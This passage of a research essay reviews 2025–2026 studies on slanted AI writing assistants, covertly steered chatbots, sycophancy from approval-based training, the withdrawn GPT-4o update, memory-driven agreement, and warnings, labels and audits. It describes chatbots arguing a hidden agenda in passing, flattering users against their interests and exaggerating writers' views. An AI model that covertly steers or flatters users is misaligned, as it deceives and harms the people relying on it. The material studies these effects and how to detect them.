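In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier step, how the arguments get into the text. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each point.

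Writers usually began with ideas of their own, such as friends made during the pandemic. When they paused, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they stopped thinking to read it. They then considered whether they agreed with it, which takes less effort than thinking of something to say. If they didn't disagree, many accepted the suggestion and added examples from their own lives, and by then the argument felt like their own.

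One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health. "They weren't wrong," the participant said. Another said they hadn't been influenced, since they had rejected some of the suggestions.

Writers felt in control because they could refuse any sentence, but they couldn't control which sentences the assistant suggested. Someone who believes that social media both connects people and spreads lies will agree with suggestions that make either point. If the assistant suggests only sentences about lies, her post can end up one-sided even though she believes every sentence she accepted. This is another case of selective presentation, except that the person reading the selected facts is also writing them down.

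Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their analysis adds detail to its result but doesn't independently confirm it. The topic "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in posts by writers who used it. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had almost four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

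The causation may partly run the other way, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so somebody who started a sentence about addiction would see suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical assistant still wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

On average, writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session, and writers apparently spent much of that time reading and judging them.

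### What readers see

An assistant can also change how a writer's opinion looks to others, even if nobody has told it to favour a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, a few bullet points or the finished paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

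About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem friendlier, better educated and richer. The changes were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models changed the claims in essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

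The assistants in this study mostly exaggerated the writer's own view, whereas the slanted assistants in the earlier experiments pulled people towards a different one. Someone who supports a tax rise still argues for it, but comes across to readers as more determined than in their original text. If many people write this way, the public will look more divided than it is.

Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, yet they approved the paragraphs that had this effect. The researchers reduced the exaggeration by about half by having the model write several drafts and using reward models to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent stance. But writers then preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%. Drafts that made them look less extreme also made them look less clear and confident, and they had liked looking clear and confident. A company that trains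 its assistant on customer ratings would therefore have little reason to make the change.

The AI versions were also slightly more persuasive, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and undetectable where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself has consequences. But the AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the larger advantage may partly reflect that weakness.

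### A chatbot that argued in passing

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Insertions like these are hard to miss, so a company that wanted to influence people would presumably be more careful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well a careful attempt would work.

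They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and a phone version. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences to personalise the new one from the start.

For the first four weeks, participants did weekly tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data, and their trust in the platform rose a little. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. The 1,422 people in the covert group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of them also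 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to bring up basic income only where it fitted, at most once in a conversation, and in a sentence or two. If a closing paragraph on the subject seemed forced, software removed it before the user saw it.

Basic income was a favourable topic for the persuader. Most Americans don't have fixed opinions on it, and it has some connection to everyday questions about jobs, money and automation. It is also a policy that AI companies might plausibly want to promote.

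### How rarely the subject came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of basic income. The team then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

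The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or a little over two per person in eight weeks. It clearly argued its assigned side in only about half of these mentions. It was worse at arguing against basic income than for it, and often listed the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

It would have had even fewer openings on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The 2026 midterm elections came up in about 0.7%, although they were weeks away. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

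At the Claude rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every five months. This is an average, and a few people probably account for many of these conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

### One open conversation moved people ten times as far

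After eight weeks, the covert group had moved 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale) towards the side the chatbot argued for. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction.

The openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on the same scale. The slanted writing suggestions about school tests had roughly the same effect, though on a different topic.

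The researchers also calculated that the covert argument would have shifted a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point. The interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so this effect can't be distinguished from zero. The open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 points.

These results may help explain why the large effects in persuasion experiments are hard to find elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of them in the real world, and Simon (2026) suggests in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence. But the absence of visible effects is little evidence against weak covert steering. Velez and colleagues could barely detect it, even though they knew exactly what to look for, had measured people's opinions in advance and surveyed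 2,566 of them at the end.

### Why rarity is only part of the answer

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never saw the argument. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people with at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side by 51 percentage points. If the other 49% were unaffected, the effect on those who did see the argument was

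0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If each exposed person had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the covert group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found.

Fading probably explains some of the remaining gap. People answered the survey straight after the open conversation, but days or weeks after a covert mention. Among those who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14 SD. This figure is only suggestive, because these people may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. In the study of 19 models, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would also be about 0.14 SD after a month, twice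 the covert effect among those exposed.

A passing remark is also a weaker argument than a conversation. In a typical covert mention, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who heard the covert argument heard it between two and three times on average, so the overall totals were closer than those counts. Two sentences at the end of advice on a household budget may have little effect because the user is thinking about the budget. The open conversation made people think about basic income, state their objections and read replies to them.

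More exposure to persuasion didn't seem to change opinions more. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

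This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dividing the overall effect by the average of 1.2 persuasive conversations gives about 0.03 SD per conversation, so one extra conversation should have added too little for the experiment to detect reliably. Many more mentions could still add up.

In a test before launch, both AI models moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation when they argued openly, so the choice of models doesn't explain the weak result.

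### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them. Both differences were about 0.12 or 0.13 SD, several times the change in their opinions about basic income. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend.

A company that tried covert steering would get a barely detectable change in opinion and somewhat less satisfied customers. More forceful persuasion would work better but be much easier to notice. People rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher for bias. In a simulation, the researchers also gave the same opening messages to a chatbot with the openly persuasive instruction, and a reward model rated the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs.

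The evidence for a commercial cost is weak. Willingness to continue fell by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the drop was barely statistically significant. Trust did not fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. But the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week, so the number of messages wouldn't show whether unpaid users would have left. Leaving a commercial chatbot that holds years of conversations is also harder than leaving a research platform.

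These results could be consistent with the finding that users of the writing assistants mostly failed to notice the slant. An average change of 0.13 points on a five-point scale can arise if a small minority becomes suspicious and everyone else notices nothing. The platform's users had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, and they had eight weeks to see the same policy come up again.

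### What a determined company could do differently

The experiment's design made covert persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose a topic on which people's opinions are weakly held, paid participants to chat and added features that steered them towards economic subjects. A chatbot that tried to change votes in a presidential election would face firmer opinions and have fewer opportunities to influence them.

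Other features of the study made steering harder. The instruction was cautious, and the researchers used only a system prompt. A company could also train its model to persuade, which had large effects on some models in the study of 19, or have it draw on slanted sources. It could favour one political side across many subjects instead of pushing a single policy, which would create far more chances to steer users but also give outside audits more chances to detect the slant. People have used some commercial chatbots for years, not four weeks, and may trust them more.

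The sample also limits the conclusions. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited ended up in the experiment, and 52% of participants were Democrats while 16% were Republicans. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was small, so nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

Even a small average effect could matter when a chatbot has many users. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, and Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip one. But a shift of 0.034 SD in opinions on a little-discussed policy doesn't imply that the same method would change even a small share of votes for a candidate.

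### When the researchers assigned the subject

Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment before the main one, and its results were less reassuring. In July 2026 they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, left out the harms unless the user raised them, and looked for sources that supported its case. The other gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with their chatbot.

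On a five-question survey in the same period, people with the slanted chatbot were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than people with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of passing mentions. Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed the instructions, the difference was still 0.101 SD. It then fell to 0.06 to 0.08 SD for several weeks, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero.

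| What people experienced | Topic | Effect when first measured | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mentions over eight weeks | Basic income | 0.034 SD | Not measured |
| An assigned discussion with a hidden slant | Social media and mental health | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks, 0.03 SD after nine |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Basic income | 0.36 SD | Not measured |

Most of the change was in answers to two questions about harm. People who used the slanted chatbot agreed less that too much social media harms young people's mental health, and less that scientists consider it harmful. The difference on scientists' views was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks after the first survey. Users' views on whether social media keeps friends and families connected hardly changed, perhaps because they could judge that from experience, whereas few people know the research on mental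 health well enough to notice what a summary leaves out.

The comparison with a balanced chatbot is a strength, because both groups discussed the subject and only the slant differed. But the researchers had not registered this experiment in advance. It also covered a different topic from the main experiment, the chatbot argued at greater length, and people answered the survey sooner after the conversation, so the larger effect can't be credited to the assigned subject alone.

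### Why a lesson is more like the assigned discussion

A personalised lesson is probably more like the social media discussion than like eight weeks of casual chat. This is an inference, since none of these researchers tested a slanted course. Covert steering was difficult in casual chat mainly because the subject seldom came up. A student who asks for ten lessons on personal finance raises the subject herself. If the operator wants her to favour one kind of pension, the chatbot can promote it in every lesson on saving, and she won't find it odd that pensions keep coming up.

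A learner also gives the subject of a lesson her full attention. The remarks about basic income were made in passing, in conversations about something else, whereas a teacher explains the subject at length and answers her questions. She expects the teacher to decide what to include, and as a beginner she can't easily tell when something relevant is missing.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments that are closer to this situation than casual chat is. People worked on assigned political tasks with a chatbot that had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. One task required them to form opinions on subjects they knew little about. As the title indicates, the slant could influence their decisions.

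Exercises may strengthen the effect. If the course asks the student to write a paragraph on why people should start a pension early, she will put the argument into her own words and add examples from her own life, much as the writers with slanted assistants did. Teachers set such exercises because they help people remember material, and they should help just as much when the material is one-sided.

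For other reasons, a lesson may have less influence. Many lessons, such as those on fractions or Python, leave little room for a slant. A student at school also hears from teachers and classmates and reads other books, and an exam may expose what the course left out. The effect of the assigned discussion had mostly faded after nine weeks, but that exposure was brief, whereas a course could repeat its slant every week until the student made her decision.

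## Advice that adapts to the user and the pull towards agreement

The slanted chatbots in the experiments on covert steering had instructions to push people towards a conclusion. A chatbot can also mislead people when its developer only wants to satisfy them. As Barnes warned in 2021, training on customers' ratings can reward a chatbot for telling people what they want to hear.

Suppose the finance student, who still owes money on her credit card, tells the chatbot that she plans to put her spare $200 a month into a share fund. An accurate reply would say that the card charges 22% interest, more than the fund is likely to earn, so she should pay off the card first. A flattering reply would praise her for investing so young and help her choose a fund.

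### How training on approval can reward flattery

Suppose 100 people compare the two replies and 60 prefer the flattering one. Sensible people could make that choice, because the reply is encouraging and helps with what she asked, and they don't have to pay the interest on her card.

A reward model trained on these choices scores the flattering reply ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher by the formula given earlier. If 30% of the chatbot's drafts flatter her and the software sends the highest-scoring of four drafts, she gets flattery whenever at least one of the four flatters, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. The result would be the same if only 51 of the 100 people had preferred flattery, because the software picks the higher score however small the lead. A weak preference among raters can therefore raise the share of flattering replies from 30% to 76%.

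Developers usually combine approval with other signals. Suppose a second signal rewards accuracy and gives the accurate reply a lead of 0.3 points. Which reply wins then depends on the weights:

| Weights | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accuracy, 30% approval | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 50% accuracy, 50% approval | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A developer who gave approval more weight, hoping to make the chatbot more helpful, would make flattery the winning reply without intending to.

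Real users can also give high ratings to conversations that harm them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make decisions, and those users at first rated them positively.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

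The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and followed the users' feedback. That feedback came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new training signal, so the trial would not reveal flattery as a problem if users liked it.

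By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published no figures for the weights and described no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal probably contributed, but this has not been proven. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer more personalisation features. Long-term satisfaction is a better target if the student eventually notices what the credit card cost her, but she may never do so.

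### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so preferring it doesn't necessarily mean preferring flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophancy only when a model endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They examined three large collections of human ratings that developers can use to train models.

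The two replies were equally agreeable in most comparisons in two of the collections, and in about 40% in the third. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. These figures include cases where the user was right. The results differed most between collections when the user needed correcting. When users made unsound claims about morals or personal relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Raters from five countries, recruited for a project on diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by changing who rates the replies and what those raters see.

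Models can also learn to agree too much when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for desirable qualities such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained one copy of a small model with criteria that emphasised each quality, and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first copy agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect, whereas some randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

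### What agreeable advice does to a quarrel

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually want an outside opinion, but the chatbot gets only their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 models respond and how agreeable responses affect people.

The models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A coin toss would have produced nearly the same result, so this figure alone can't separate flattery from poor judgement. General advice questions provide better evidence, because there the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder describes one person who asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park without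 bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments on people in a 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable in one group, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable in the other.

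On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments, participants wrote to the other person in an imagined conflict, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeing reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

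In one experiment, people trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but it influenced them just as much. People also described a chatbot that agreed with them as objective or fair about as often as a critical one.

These experiments compared two extremes, with no balanced adviser and no group without advice. If the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves, some of the difference must come from that. It is also unsurprising that people preferred an adviser that didn't call them immoral. In the discussions of real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so feeling more in the right wasn't necessarily a mistake. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm, because in those the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong.

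### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. For spring 2026, Anthropic searched about 639,000 conversations with Claude for requests for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then used new training data on guidance, and its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Developers can evidently reduce the problem when they measure it, though Anthropic was evaluating its own model.

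Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing. When the models had no personal information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. The average was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

### How profiles and memories change the replies

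When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies found that memory broadly increased sycophancy in many models, though not all.

In the 14-model test, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase fell to 2.4 points when tens of thousands of words of maths, science and coding questions separated the profile from the message. Because the users were invented and the messages were written to elicit inappropriate agreement, these figures measure the models' sensitivity to a profile and don't indicate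 how often real users get bad advice.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how models gave personal advice with and without their conversation history. Memory profiles drawn from the conversations raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly in GPT 5.1.

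Switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested in *PersistBench* (2026), but about 30% of replies still failed. The AI judge had access to the stored memories even when the model didn't, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as sycophancy.

For the finance student, which model she uses probably matters more than whether it has her profile. How she asks may matter too, since "Is this a good idea?" leaves more room for disagreement than "I've decided to invest".

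### Five days of advice about relationships

Profiles and memories might also make people trust a chatbot more. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in their five-day trial of relationship advice, comparing chatbots that had a survey profile, a memory of earlier sessions, or neither (the control). Both groups with personalised chatbots rated theirs as much more personal than the control group did.

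Perceived competence and usefulness, like closeness, rose with repeated use at about the same rate in every group. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 0.06 points higher with a survey profile than without one, with a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way. The profile could therefore have increased closeness slightly, but not by a large amount.

Personalisation at first made people less willing to follow advice. After each session, participants rated, again on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group, and the survey group scored 0.39 points lower. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the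 first day. The researchers note that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control version, and this may be the cause. Their estimates imply that the survey group's gap had shrunk by about half by the fifth day.

To test whether people relied on AI too much, the researchers asked them to list uses for a paperclip and promised a bonus for valid ones. Participants could open a list of 20 AI suggestions, half of which were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. The memory group accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (0.17 SD), but not detectably more impossible ones.

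There is only weak evidence that memory makes people more receptive to good suggestions without making them gullible. The result for plausible suggestions was exploratory and one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Some of the "impossible" uses also work, since a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle. Paperclip uses are also a poor stand-in for personal advice, which is harder to judge than whether a paperclip will slice bread.

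People in the memory group may also have revealed more about themselves. Their disclosures increased faster from day to day than the control group's, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. If this exploratory result holds up, a chatbot with memory would gather more personal information to use the next day, without people noticing how much they had shared.

### Less comfortable asking people

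After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a friend, while one that works from a survey seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace people. But comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

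The conversation topics may have contributed to the decline. One day's topic was setting boundaries, with prompts about a relationship that drains the participant, and another's was a time when somebody had hurt them. Thinking about these for a week could make anyone warier of confiding in people. The trial had no group that discussed the same topics with a person or wrote about them in a diary, so it can't show that AI caused the decline.

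### Whether personal data makes AI irresistible

The trial is good evidence against the strongest form of this fear. When people gave the survey chatbot details of their personality, politics, health and goals, it did not become noticeably closer to them or more persuasive. This fits the study of 19 models, in which tailoring political messages had a small benefit.

But a chatbot can mislead someone without changing her mind. The finance student already wants to invest, so a chatbot that agrees with her doesn't have to persuade her. Her profile could make the chatbot more likely to agree, and she would then make the worse decision even if her trust in it stayed the same. The trial could not detect this, because it did not measure the quality of the advice or whether the chatbot agreed too readily.

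The chatbot was also unusually restrained. When the researchers noticed in a pilot that it made conversations more emotional, they changed its instructions to prevent this. They told the personalised versions to use only relevant details, and to do so subtly. A company that wanted people to talk for longer might make the opposite choices. It might also do things the trial didn't test, such as drawing on emails and browsing history or letting the model guess at things the user never said.

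The trial also lasted only five days. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, and at that rate the average would reach the top of the scale after about 17 more sessions. The increase must therefore level off, but the trial was too short to show when, or whether users would by then feel closer to a chatbot with months of memories than to one with none.

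## Warnings, audits and laws against covert influence

A short warning can make a chatbot less effective at changing people's political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to shift their opinions. Some of them first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

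In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, but it argued a randomly chosen side with people near the middle of the scale.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the 48% figure implies. That figure is an average of percentages from 32 comparisons. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced movement by 2.1 points, a cut of only 25%. The two calculations weight the comparisons differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise (the interval runs from 0.5 to 16.3).

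In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced movement by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, which is not a detectable difference, though with about 400 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. People can probably work out a chatbot's side from its first reply, so the useful part of the warning may be that the chatbot has a side at all.

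### Whether a warning would also blunt good teaching

Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale after the warning, which could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion without putting them off AI. But a student can trust AI as much as before and still discount a particular AI lesson. The researchers leave open whether a warning would also reduce the influence of accurate AI, and they tested the warning only on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides.

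Suppose a course makes 100 claims, of which 95 are true, and a student believes 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. She ends up with 76 true beliefs and 4 false ones. If a warning halved both numbers, she would lose 38 true beliefs to avoid 2 false ones. In a mostly accurate course, a warning is worth having only if it makes her doubt the false claims much more than the true ones.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had 274 Americans either watch a video on the history of AI or play a game in which they took the part of a language model in training. A chatbot then asked them to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel. Playing the game cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% overall, and fewer players than video watchers said yes in each of the three situations, including the charity appeal.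 Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the scam. This looks like discernment, but the difference may be chance because it comes from small groups of people who had already agreed to pay.

A general warning on every lesson therefore seems a poor idea. It would make more sense to warn the finance student when the chatbot starts recommending products than when it explains compound interest.

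### Labels that only identify the AI

Many proposed rules require a simpler notice telling people that they are talking to an AI or reading its work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared such a label with a fuller disclosure. Their 1,500 British participants each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies on which the study of 19 models had found strong effects. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label based on the EU's design. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

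The label told people little they didn't know, since 98 to 99% of every group realised they were talking to an AI. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a label also made little difference when most people didn't recognise the AI's work. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used short written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, and only 31% of readers without a label guessed that an AI had written them. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet it changed the messages' effect by 0.1 points, with an interval of about 1.8 points either way. The label called the author an "expert" AI model, though, which may have reassured people.

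Other studies have found that people view arguments less favourably when told an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. People may still be swayed by an argument they judge unpersuasive, though, and this matters most for flattery.

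In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and it took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, depending on the kind of trust. The warning did not detectably make them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a benefit only if the interval excluded 0.15 SD. For feeling in the right, the interval reached 0.19 SD, so a small benefit remains possible.

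People who learn that a chatbot is meant to change their minds can argue back, and those who saw the instructions in the British experiment reported doing so. A flattering chatbot gives them nothing to argue against, so a warning may protect the finance student better from a sales pitch than from praise for a plan she already likes.

### How an audit could find a slant

Nobody can disclose a chatbot's hidden goal without knowing about it. Users' suspicions are a weak guide, since people with the slanted chatbot in the eight-week experiment were only slightly more likely to call it biased. An outside auditor can pose as several users, send the same questions from each account and compare the answers.

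Suppose the company behind the finance course sells pensions. The auditor invents two students with the same age, salary, credit-card debt at 22% interest and $200 a month to spare. In one profile, the student's parents retired poor and she fears the same. Her fear doesn't change the interest she pays, so both students should hear about paying off the card. The auditor writes down in advance what a good answer should cover, asks each student's chatbot 100 times what to do with the $200, and has someone who can't see the profiles mark the answers.

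| What the marker counts (invented figures) | Student with no stated fear | Student who fears poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false statement | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Answers that mention paying off the card first | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Answers that recommend the company's pension | 30 of 100 | 61 of 100 |

A check for errors would miss the omission, but it shows up as a gap of 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. Collecting many answers per student is essential because chatbots' answers vary randomly. With only ten answers per student, the margin would be about 39 points, so a 24-point gap could be due to chance.

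This comparison finds only differences between users. If the chatbot left out the credit card in 42% of its answers to all users, the two columns would match. To catch a slant that affects everyone, the auditor has to compare the answers with the list of points written in advance, with rival chatbots' answers, or with answers from the same model without the company's instructions.

Small slants take more data to detect. If the chatbot recommended the pension to one student in 60% of answers and to the other in 50%, 100 answers per student would give a margin of error of 14 points, too wide to detect the difference. Pooling ten lessons, for 1,000 answers per student, would cut the margin to about 4 points if the lessons were independent. The auditor should run the whole course, not just the first lesson, because a slant can build up in small steps. She should also repeat the audit every few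 weeks, because the company can change its model or instructions overnight.

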